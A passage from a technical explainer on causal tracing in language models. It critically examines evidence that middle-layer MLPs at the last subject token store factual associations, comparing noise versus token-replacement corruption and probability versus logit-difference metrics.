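Meng and colleagues also compared the traces with integrated gradients, the technique behind Dai and colleagues' attribution scores. On the same prompts, integrated gradients produced scattered maps that singled out neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that causal tracing is more informative. The result also means that gradients provide no independent support for the early site. However, the two methods measure different things, since tracing replaces a whole vector at once, while integrated gradients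 add up the model's responses to many small changes.

From these results, Meng and colleagues formed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when the model processes the last subject token, each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs remembered properties of it. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

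The averages don't establish two parts of the hypothesis. The traces show where restoring clean outputs helps, but not whether those outputs contain remembered properties of the subject. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. They based this not on the traces but on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that swapping adjacent layers of BERT changed its behaviour very little. Ten-layer windows don't separate the layers well enough to test this conjecture.

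### How much individual facts differ from the average

Averaging over facts that peak in different places gives a curve with a lower peak. Suppose two facts each have a total effect of 20 points. An MLP window at layer 12 recovers all of it for the first fact, a window at layer 24 recovers all of it for the second, and other windows recover nothing. The average curve then has two peaks of 10 points, whereas averaging the effect of each fact's best window gives 20.

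When Meng and colleagues chose the best hidden state at the last subject token for each fact, the average probability of the correct answer rose to 19.5%, a gain of 11.0 points over the corrupted run. Choosing the best MLP window for each fact raised it to 23.6%, a gain of 15.1 points, or about 82% of the total effect. They describe this as nearly restoring the original prediction. The best attention window for each fact gave 19.4%.

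The best place to restore MLP outputs evidently varies more between facts than the best place to restore attention. For attention, using one location for all facts gives an average of 16.5%, only 2.9 points below the average when the best location is chosen separately for each fact. For MLP windows, the averages are 15.0% and 23.6%, a difference of 8.6 points. The variation may be in the layer, the token, or both.

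The 23.6% is likely to be too high because it is based on the highest of many noisy measurements. A prompt with seven tokens has 336 possible windows. The search for the best MLP window also covered every token, while the search for the best hidden state was restricted to the last subject token. That restriction was needed because the final hidden state at the prompt's last token always recovers the full clean probability. The 19.5% and 23.6% therefore come from searches over different parts of the grid, and their difference doesn't show that MLP outputs matter more than hidden states.

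Even with the best layer chosen for each fact, restoring a single state at the last subject token recovers only about 60% of the total effect. Recovery may be incomplete because other damaged tokens interfere with the later layers, because some of the information reaches the end of the prompt by other routes, or because the last subject token is the wrong place to look for some facts.

GPT-2 XL also answers some facts more confidently than others. If the average clean probability is 27.0%, at most 54% of the facts can have a probability of 50% or higher, because a larger share would push the average above 27.0%. The model therefore gave the correct token a probability below 50% for at least 46% of the "known" facts. Corruption can lower a clean probability of 5% by at most 5 points, so a fact like that has little influence on an average measured in points. The published curves therefore mostly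 reflect facts that the model predicts with some confidence, and readers could easily miss a different pattern among the uncertain ones.

### Facts that do not fit the pattern

Meng and colleagues published single-fact traces in the appendix, many of which follow the average pattern. Three of the traces concern people whose names vary in complexity and background, and two concern a company and a brand. In all five, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name is decisive. The same is true for NTFS, a file system developed by Microsoft. The tokenizer splits that name into separate letters, so its last token is the final letter.

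Windows Media Player has the same developer, but its trace looks different. The decisive MLP outputs are at "Windows", the first word of the name, and the last words matter little. The state at "Windows" can't depend on the words after it, so whatever the model retrieves there isn't specific to the media player. The model most likely associates the word "Windows" with Microsoft, which happens to be enough for the right answer.

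NTFS and Windows Media Player have the same answer and relation, so the difference probably lies in the names, since "Windows" is a name by itself and "N" is not. CounterFact marks all of "Windows Media Player" as the subject because that is the entity in the underlying database, but a model may not need the full name to recall the answer. In this case, the early site would be better described as the first token at which the name is sufficient for the answer.

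The Windows trace also complicates the role of attention. In the simple account, attention matters mostly at the end of the prompt, where it collects the result. In this trace, some of the information seems to pass through attention earlier, at "Media", the word after "Windows". Attention there appears to move information from one part of the name to another.

For the fact that **Mitsubishi Electric** has its headquarters in Tokyo, the state that matters is at "Mitsubishi". Restoring the state at "Electric" has no strong positive effect. As with Windows, the beginning of the name may be enough. Other large Mitsubishi companies also have their headquarters in Tokyo, so the model could answer correctly without distinguishing between them.

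If that explanation is right, the decisive token should depend on the question as well as on the name. Mitsubishi companies have different founding dates, so a model would need the second word to give the correct date for Mitsubishi Electric. The states within the name would be the same whichever question followed, but the later tokens would have to take their information from "Electric" instead of "Mitsubishi".

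The trace for Madame de Montesson, a French noblewoman who died in Paris, raises a more basic problem. When GPT-2 XL completes a sentence about where she died, the decisive word is "Madame", a title that suggests a Frenchwoman without identifying her. Paris is a reasonable guess for any Frenchwoman, so the trace is consistent with the model having no information about this particular person.

If that is right, the example is better described as a lack of recall than as recall at an unusual token. A lucky guess also passes Meng and colleagues' test for known facts, and guessing is plausible in CounterFact because many of its facts share an answer. The averages combine any such guesses with real recall, and the number of guesses among the 1,000 facts is unknown.

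For the Mitsubishi and Montesson prompts, Meng and colleagues also plotted the effects at single tokens, layer by layer. In both, an earlier word in the name had strong effects and the last token of the name did not. In one, the effect at the last token was negative, so restoring its clean state made the correct answer less likely than leaving it corrupted. The whole name was available at the last token, which could draw on everything before it, but the model did not rely on the name there.

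In the piano example, no MLP window anywhere in the subject's name appears decisive. Meng and colleagues call this a typical low-confidence trace and think the model guesses that the subject might play the piano mainly from the word "performing" in the prompt. If the model answers mostly from the prompt's wording, it can do so while retrieving little or nothing about the person, so a rule about which subject token matters doesn't apply.

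The trace can't fully confirm this reading, because "performing" is outside the subject and received no noise. Any effect from restoring a state at that word must come from information about the subject that attention had already moved there. If the model guessed from "performing" alone, the noise would not change its guess, and the trace would show no effect. Testing whether the model depends on the word would require changing the word.

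Another single-token plot shows a prompt in which the last subject token has only a weak effect and no other part of the name has a strong one. Meng and colleagues did not report how many of the 1,000 facts fit each pattern, and one can't estimate it from the examples, which they chose to illustrate particular points. Averaging also makes exceptions hard to see. The strong effect at "Mitsubishi", for example, is averaged with the weaker first-token effects from the many facts that require the whole name.

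The exceptions therefore limit the rule in different ways. For Windows Media Player and Mitsubishi Electric, the model still seems to use a name, but a shorter one than the dataset specifies. For Madame de Montesson, it may use only a general cue within the name, and in the piano example it may hardly use the name. Hase and colleagues later took the largest effect at any token. That measure would detect "Windows", "Mitsubishi" and "Madame" equally well, so it would not distinguish recalling a fact about Mitsubishi from guessing based on a title.

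## What the MLPs at the last subject token contribute

Restoring the hidden state at the last subject token often brings back much of the answer's probability, but it doesn't show which modules produced the information. Suppose researchers restore the state at "le" after layer 5. That vector contains everything the model had added by then. It also gives the MLPs in layers 6 to 47 a cleaner input at "le", which changes their outputs. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector may already have contained the information needed to predict it, or later MLPs may have computed that information from the vector.

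### How severing works

Meng and colleagues used severing to distinguish these two cases. They first record the MLP outputs at the chosen token in the corrupted run. Then they restore the hidden state at one layer, as in an ordinary trace, but hold the later MLP outputs at that token at their recorded values. With an asterisk marking values from the corrupted run, the hidden state at a later layer $k$ is

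$$\text{ordinary:}\quad h_{i,k} = h_{i,l}^{\mathrm{clean}} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(a_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\right)$$

$$\text{severed:}\quad h_{i,k} = h_{i,l}^{\mathrm{clean}} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(a_{i,j} + m_{i,j}^{*}\right)$$

In the ordinary version, the MLPs in later layers respond to the clean vector. In the severed version, their outputs are held at the values they would have without the restoration, so the clean vector can affect the answer only by routes that bypass them, most directly through attention from later tokens. MLPs at other tokens still run normally, so severing at "le" does not test the MLPs at "downtown".

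The part of the effect that depends on later MLPs at the same token is the gap between the two indirect effects:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{i,l} = \mathrm{IE}_{i,l} - \mathrm{IE}_{i,l}^{\mathrm{severed}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring the vector at "le" after layer 5 recovers 6 points of probability normally but only 1 point with the MLPs frozen. Five of the six points then depend on later MLPs processing the vector. If restoring it after layer 25 recovers 5 points normally and 4.5 with the MLPs frozen, the vector at layer 25 already contains nearly everything needed for the recovery.

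For comparison, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the attention outputs at the token frozen and the MLPs left free.

### The pattern in GPT-2 XL

Across the 1,000 facts, states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the later MLPs were frozen and could not respond to them, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. Meng and colleagues also published severed traces for single facts, and in five of these the states also stop depending on the MLPs at higher layers.

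The likely explanation is that a low-layer state at "le" identifies the name in a form that the rest of the model can't yet use to answer the question. The MLPs convert it into a more usable form, and by the higher layers the hidden state already includes their contribution. This supports the idea that restoring the state at layer 15, where the average effect peaks, works partly by giving the next few MLPs a clean input.

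Meng and colleagues put the transition at about layer 18, where they say MLP outputs begin to switch "from acting as keys to values". Below that layer, an MLP's output mainly helps later MLPs find the right information, while above it, attention can pass the output on directly. On this reading, the model takes several steps to recall a fact at the subject.

If recall works this way, it should fail when the MLPs don't receive a suitable input early enough. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes what may be such a failure in three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model. The underlying language models use early-layer MLPs to recall facts about an entity named in text, but the LLaVA models don't do this for entities in images. Two other image models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show the same two sites for text and images, so the failure isn't inherent to image input.

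### How much the comparison with attention proves

Restoring a state after layer 5 leaves 42 later MLPs to freeze, while restoring one after layer 40 leaves only seven, so the gap would shrink towards the top of the network even if every MLP mattered equally. But the gap becomes small well before the top, which suggests that the MLPs in the upper half add little at this token that the answer depends on.

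Freezing attention removes just as many modules and has no comparable effect, so the loss in the low layers isn't simply due to freezing a large part of the network. But this is a weak test of whether attention matters. In an ordinary restored run, only the state at "le" is clean, and the states at "Space" and "Need" are still corrupted, so attention at "le" takes in mostly damaged information from the earlier tokens whether or not it is frozen. Freezing removes only the changes that come from the clean state at "le".

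The MLPs at "le", by contrast, take their whole input from that position. Restoring its state can change their outputs much more, so freezing them can remove more of the effect. Some of the difference between the two severing results may therefore come from the experiment's design. Choe and colleagues later found that severing could understate the role of attention in Qwen models, where a knockout showed that attention played a substantial role.

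The frozen MLP outputs come from the corrupted run, so they may also favour other cities, as with the "Los" and "San" completions in Arora's replication. Adding them to a clean state could push the model away from "Seattle" as well as remove the MLPs' usual contribution. The gap combines both effects, so it doesn't measure how much useful information the MLPs normally add.

### Severing in GPT-J and the choice of layers to edit

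In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used severing to decide which layers to change with MEMIT, the method the paper introduces for changing thousands of facts at once. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, with ten draws of noise for each.

Freezing the MLPs at the last subject token again greatly reduced the effect of restoring early states. This reduction shrank after layer 8, less than a third of the way through the network. The corresponding point in GPT-2 XL is layer 18 of 48, nearly two fifths of the way through. Freezing attention did not shift the curve of effects across layers.

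In GPT-J, unlike in GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that attention there gathers the pieces of the name into one vector, from which the MLPs recall facts. They cite the severing result as evidence that attention isn't an important mediator of the recall itself.

The two attention results are compatible because they concern different stages. Restoring the early attention outputs brings back information from the other subject tokens that the noise had destroyed. Severing starts from a clean hidden state. If that state comes from after the first few layers, it already includes the information attention gathered, and freezing attention in later layers doesn't remove it. The experiment supports a division of labour in which attention assembles the name first, but it doesn't show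 that the MLPs could recall anything without attention.

Based on the severing result, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues chose to edit the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, where they judged the gap to be largest. The original ROME method changes one fact at a time and edits a single layer. MEMIT spreads each change over all six layers. Each MLP can supply part of the change because all six add their outputs to the same hidden state.

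The gap at layer 3 reflects the combined contribution of all the MLPs after layer 3, but not the MLP in layer 3 itself. A large gap at some layer therefore means that later MLPs contribute substantially, and the layers where the gap closes are a better sign of which ones. If the gap were still large at layer 8 and had disappeared by layer 12, the MLPs in layers 9 to 12 would be the most likely contributors. Layers 3 to 8 are a reasonable choice for an editing method, but severing the MLPs doesn't establish the exact limits of that range.

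### The localized factual association hypothesis, claim by claim

Evidence from severing is much more relevant to some parts of the localized factual association hypothesis than to others. The table lists the hypothesis's claims, with the conjecture about the middle layers in the last row.

| Claim | What severing adds |
|---|---|
| MLPs do the recalling | Good evidence that the effect of early states depends on later MLPs at the same token, but weaker evidence that attention there is unimportant |
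| They do it in the middle layers | Support for a broad range, ending around layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, with no sharp limits |
| They do it at the last subject token | Little, because the test freezes MLPs at the token where it restores the state. This claim depends on comparing ordinary traces across tokens |
| Attention copies the result to the end | Nothing direct, because the frozen attention modules are at the subject and not at the end of the prompt |
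| Any middle layer could hold any fact | Nothing, because the test freezes all the later MLPs together |

Severing the MLPs also does not show whether their weights contain the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, since they might only be reformatting information that earlier layers already retrieved.

The conjecture about middle layers has two parts. The first concerns what a layer could hold if someone wrote a fact into it. The second is that the choice and arrangement of individual middle layers have no further special role when the model recalls a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) provides evidence on the second part from two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

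They look for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject's tokens for the model to answer. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". They first find the earliest layer after which they can hold the hidden states at Merkel's tokens fixed for the rest of the run without losing the answer. Then they search for earlier layers to skip. They pass the output of one chosen layer straight to the next, and fill the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

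For most facts, the last necessary layer was in the early to middle part of the network, which agrees with the older results. But the minimal sets contained more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set that was longer and reached deeper into the network. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer or continuous range is responsible for a given fact.

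This is evidence that the middle layers aren't interchangeable during recall. Removing any layer from a minimal set makes the model lose the answer, even though other layers are available. The result also fits the finding that restoring a single MLP output in GPT-2 XL had almost no effect. But because there are alternative sets, a layer can be essential to one route and unnecessary to another. Hochman and colleagues also skip whole layers, attention and MLP together, so their result doesn't show how much the MLPs contribute. It also doesn't rule out the other part of the conjecture, since an editor might still be able to write a new fact into one layer.

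### What the subject's hidden state contains

Severing shows that the answer depends on MLPs at the subject, but it doesn't show what those MLPs add. Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by applying the model's final prediction step to hidden states from earlier layers, which turns each state into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. They took the top 50 tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, after removing common words and word fragments from the passages. They called the result the attributes rate.

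At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the other positions tested. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Little of this came from the input, since the average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, and even the best single token in each name averaged 19.3%.

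Most of the increase depended on the early MLPs. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. They also found individual MLP value vectors that promoted relevant words, such as one in layer 4 that promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer" when the subject was Leonard Bernstein. They selected their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such vectors are.

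These results change the most likely interpretation of a positive trace at the early site. The restored state may contain many properties of the Space Needle, including its city, without singling out "Seattle". This is expected when the subject comes before the relation, because with causal attention the state at the subject can't depend on later tokens.

The important MLPs in this experiment were in lower layers than the ones Meng and colleagues emphasised, but the two results may still be compatible. Zeroing an early MLP also changes the input to every later MLP, so the knockout picks out both layers that prepare the lookup and layers that perform it. Restoring a window of clean outputs has more effect at layers whose outputs are useful without further processing. Zeroing ten layers near the bottom of the network may also disrupt it in ways unrelated to facts. The attributes rate is a rough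 measure too, because a word can appear in an article about a subject without being one of its attributes, and because the final prediction step gives only an approximate reading of early hidden states.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how information leaves the subject tokens by blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%. Relation information therefore seems to reach the last token before subject information does.

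Part of the 60% reduction is an artefact, because many of these prompts begin with the subject and GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues left attention to the first token intact, blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability by up to 40%. The two stages still occurred in the same order.

They also blocked all the subject tokens except one. The prediction usually survived when the last subject token was left unblocked, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the unblocked token was a different one. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis's claim about the last subject token, because it shows that the model usually needs that position and can also recover the prediction from it.

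Standard causal tracing can't detect the relation stage because it adds no noise to the relation words. The knockouts show that the model depends on these words, although a heat map with a bright site on either side of them can suggest that it ignores them.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, removed likely guesses and repeated the knockouts on facts that GPT-2 XL had probably memorised. Blocking the subject reduced the probability by about 80%, even more than in the original experiment. Blocking the relation tokens in early layers reduced it by 15% to 45%, so the relation stage appears weaker for real recall than it did in the original experiment.

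However, information can flow strongly from the subject even when the model's answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of attention's contribution from the subject tokens to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, this contribution was as large for false answers based on associations with the subject as for correct answers. It was consistently smaller for false answers unconnected to the subject.

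### Attention selects the answer

In the original hypothesis, attention copies the MLPs' accumulated result to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that attention also helps select the answer. They took the vector that attention adds to the last token at each layer and checked which word it promoted most. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, that word matched the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs at the last token. Blocking attention to the subject cut the 68.2% figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation tokens cut it to 31.5%.

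The answer seldom ranked at the top in the subject's hidden state. When attention extracted it, its average rank there was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. A few very poor ranks can inflate such an average, but it is hard to reconcile with plain copying. Attention seems to use the relation to promote one of the subject's attributes over many others. If so, the late site is part of recall, and Meng and colleagues' early description of it as the place where the model is merely "saying" the answer is too narrow.

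This selection still depends on the earlier processing of the subject. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave attention the subject's states from early layers instead of the current ones, the share of queries where extraction succeeded fell by up to half. Doing the same with the relation tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests that the model finishes processing them much sooner.

Some of the associations may also be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head had weights that mapped a token in the subject's name to the answer. One head mapped "iPod" to "Apple". Another mapped the "van" in Philippus van Limborch to "Amsterdam", which looks more like a guess from a Dutch name than a memory of the theologian. The analysis is approximate, because it applies the weights to token embeddings and not to the processed states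 that the heads receive. But it gives a reason to doubt that MLPs hold all the relevant associations. The severing experiments froze attention only at the subject, so they could not have detected what these heads contribute at the end of the prompt.

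## How the result depends on corruption, metric and window

Most of the evidence for the early site comes from traces with the same three settings. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise, measured effects in probability, and restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time. They also tried other kinds of noise and found much the same pattern. Zhang and Nanda varied all three settings in GPT-2 XL. When they replaced the subject with another name instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle-layer MLPs became much weaker.

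### Other kinds of noise

Causal tracing needs strong noise to work. Meng and colleagues normally used noise with a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings. When they lowered it to σ, the clean and corrupted runs differed so little that the effects of individual states were hard to detect.

They also tried drawing each entry of the noise from a uniform distribution between −3σ and 3σ. The effects were smaller than with the usual noise but still large enough to trace. One would expect some reduction, because this distribution has a standard deviation of 3σ/√3, or about 1.7σ, which makes the noise weaker as well as differently shaped.

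The usual noise is equally strong in every direction, but token embeddings vary more in some directions than others. To match this variation, Meng and colleagues also drew noise from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of a sample of token embeddings. This noise also lowered the answer's probability enough for tracing, though less than the usual noise did. Its overall strength should be close to that of the σ noise, which was too weak for tracing. Noise in the directions in which tokens normally differ therefore seems to do more damage than equally strong noise in arbitrary directions.

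The early site also still appeared when Meng and colleagues added noise to the token after the subject, though the effects were somewhat smaller. They attribute the smaller effects to the model losing some of its ability to process the relation.

All these checks used noise and kept the metric and window fixed. They show that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular noise distribution, but not that it would hold under a different kind of corruption.

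The comparison with integrated gradients, which showed neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs, is harder to interpret. Let $a$ be an activation in the corrupted run, $a + \delta$ its clean value, and $M$ the model's output as a function of that activation. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

The effect of restoring an activation equals the integral of the gradient along the path from its corrupted value to its clean value, so integrated gradients computed along this path would reproduce the causal trace exactly. Meng and colleagues instead plotted the length of the integrated-gradient vector at each state. Because a length has no sign, it can be large even where positive and negative contributions cancel.

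Their scattered maps therefore don't show that gradients can't find the early site. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use integrated gradients as a baseline for approximating patching effects. A less reliable shortcut uses only the gradient at the starting activation. They found that the shortcut's errors come mainly from nonlinearities in the layers after the patched component.

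### Replacing the subject with another name

Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from the facts that Meng and colleagues had published. The prompts in each pair have the same relation and the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). Another pairs the baseball player Honus Wagner with the American football figure Don Shula.

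In token replacement, one prompt of the pair is the corrupted version of the other. To trace the fact about the Eiffel Tower, researchers run the model on the Kinkakuji prompt and copy in activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Zhang and Nanda ran every pair in both directions and, for comparison, traced the same prompts with the usual noise added to the subject.

GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% in the original sample, so the model predicts these facts unusually confidently. Requiring equal length also limits which facts researchers can use.

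Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of five adjacent MLPs at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found the peak. With token replacement, the peak did not stand out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they repeated the comparison with windows of three and ten layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In GPT-2 Large, the effects were again more concentrated with noise.

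The plots also show large effects in the first three layers, but these effects have little to do with facts. With a window of five, the values plotted at layers 0, 1 and 2 all include the MLP in layer 0. Zhang and Nanda point out that this MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. A common explanation is that it works as an extension of the embedding, and later layers rely on its output to identify the token. If so, restoring it would bring back the identity of the token "le", which helps with every question about the Space Needle, so the effect isn't evidence of where the model recalls the city.

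There are at least two plausible reasons why replacement gives a lower peak in the middle layers. One is that it removes less information. Kinkakuji Temple is also a landmark, so the corrupted run still contains whatever the model computes for landmarks in general. Noise destroys that too, and restoring the MLP outputs may help partly by bringing it back. If so, some of the peak under noise isn't specific to Paris.

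The other possible explanation is that replacement adds evidence for a specific wrong answer. The rest of the corrupted run is about Kinkakuji, so the restored MLP outputs have to outweigh evidence for "Kyoto". With noise, there is usually no single strong competitor. The same MLP outputs would therefore have a smaller measured effect under replacement. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

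Even if token replacement gives a weaker peak, the early site can still appear. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts with token replacement and included the transformer Pythia-2.8b for comparison. In Pythia, restoring ten MLP outputs at a time had an effect at the early site but not at the late site. They did not repeat the traces with noise, so their results don't show whether noise would have produced a higher peak.

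### Whether noise disrupts the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces different results partly because it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. By a rough calculation, swapping one token for an unrelated one typically changes each entry of the embedding by about √2σ, or 1.4σ, while the noise changes it by about 3σ. The noise therefore moves the embedding about twice as far as a swap does, and mostly in directions that don't correspond to any other token.

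They looked for signs of disruption in a task that researchers understand better than factual recall. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads responsible. Some detect that "John" occurs twice and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the answer.

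Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. On 500 clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. Replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names. Under noise, the name movers' attention was split between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21).

Divided attention alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a working model has no reason to prefer one name if noise hides which name occurs twice. Restoring the S-inhibition heads to their clean values gave more convincing evidence. After corruption by replacement, restoring them brought back the full preference for the correct name, with a score of 1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery. After corruption by noise, the score was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal.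 Zhang and Nanda speculate that, under noise, damaged information also reaches the name movers by other routes.

They found another anomaly in the first layer. One head there normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but it wrongly appeared harmful in traces that used noise, though not in those that used replacement. This head takes in the noisy embedding almost directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

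The result also depends on which words researchers corrupt. Corrupting the second "John" produced traces that missed at least two of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, most versions of the method found all three. A trace detects the components that process the information the corruption changed, so two correct traces of the same behaviour can highlight different parts of the model.

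*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of phrases that make a model switch from English to French. Noise damaged the trigger words so badly that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 received incoherent inputs and could not assemble the trigger signal, even when the researchers restored a clean hidden state. Swapping in neutral words avoided some of the anomalies that noise produced.

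None of this evidence concerns the MLPs that Meng and colleagues studied, and Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They say they are not claiming that the results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also does not always give the higher peak. They had GPT-J solve arithmetic problems after two worked examples and restored single MLPs at the end of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

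Replacement doesn't fully avoid unnatural activations either. The corrupted run is an ordinary run on the Kinkakuji prompt, but the restored run mixes in a state from the Eiffel Tower prompt, a combination no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's activations outside their normal distribution.

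An unnatural activation is a problem only if it changes how the model reaches its answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens. They gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on ordinary prompts, so they knew which interventions succeeded only by activating those pathways. The distance from an altered activation to its nearest normal neighbours predicted these misleading cases poorly, and on a task about "he" and "she" it did worse than chance.

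Liu and Chen then examined unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one method that searches for an effective intervention. The GPT-2 result reduces the general worry about patching in that model, but it doesn't show whether adding noise causes the problem, because all the interventions began with ordinary prompts and none of the tasks involved factual recall. The check can also miss unusual combinations of neuron activations that are each within their normal range.

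### Probability and logit difference

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The logit difference compares the scores of the correct answer $r$ and a chosen wrong answer $r'$:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{Logit}(r) - \mathrm{Logit}(r') = \ln\frac{P(r)}{P(r')}$$

A logit difference of zero means that the model considers the two answers equally likely. With token replacement, the wrong answer is the one that belongs to the replacement, such as "Kyoto". Noise doesn't supply a particular wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the same one there. They report the recovered fraction:

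$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

The choice of metric strongly affected how important the last subject token appeared. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the prompt, five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

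| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. With that combination, the last subject token has 1.74 times the effect of the middle subject tokens, but with noise and logit difference it has a smaller effect than the middle tokens. The gap between the metrics also appeared with other window sizes, and Zhang and Nanda confirmed in GPT-J that probability gives more weight to the last subject token than logit difference does.

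Part of the reason is probably that probability responds very unevenly to changes in the logits. The average logit difference on clean prompts was 6.85. Because each prompt in a pair also serves as the other's corrupted version, the average under replacement must be −6.85. Suppose the model had to choose between only the two answers, so that the probability of the correct one was

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{LD}}}$$

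| Logit difference recovered | Logit difference | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.85 | 0.1% |
| A quarter | −3.43 | 3% |
| Half | 0 | 50% |

The first quarter of the recovery in logit difference adds about 3 percentage points to the answer's probability, and the second quarter adds about 47. If restoring a middle token recovers a quarter of the logit difference and restoring the last token recovers half, the last token has twice the effect in logit difference but about sixteen times the effect in probability. A probability metric therefore highlights places where one restoration nearly changes the answer, and makes places that contribute moderate evidence easy to miss.

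Probability is a reasonable measure for finding a single restoration that changes the model's answer, but logit difference is better for comparing how much several positions contribute. Measured by logit difference, the middle tokens of the name matter considerably.

The ratio of 0.77 still doesn't show that the model recalls facts at the middle tokens. The totals cover all layers, including the first few, where restoring the MLP may only recover the token's identity. At a middle token, that would restore part of the name, which the last token could then use. Ratios for the middle layers alone would compare recall more directly.

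The table also shows that the last subject token stands out more under replacement than under noise, regardless of metric. Token replacement therefore weakens the evidence for a peak at particular layers more than the evidence that the last subject token matters.

Probability can also miss heads that work against the correct answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, two attention heads are known to work against the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and only one of the two heads stood out. When all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head stood out. Both stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference.

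The same limit applies to facts. In Meng and colleagues' sample, the average probability after corruption was 8.47%. Restoring a state could lower that average by at most 8.47 points, but returning the model to its clean performance would raise it by 18.6 points, so helpful states can change the published averages more than harmful ones can.

Logit difference has limits too, because it doesn't detect a component that raises the logits of "Paris" and "Kyoto" equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, since such a component doesn't help the model choose between the two answers. But recognising that the answer should be a city is arguably part of completing the sentence, and researchers who want to study that step need another measure.

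### How much windows inflate the peak

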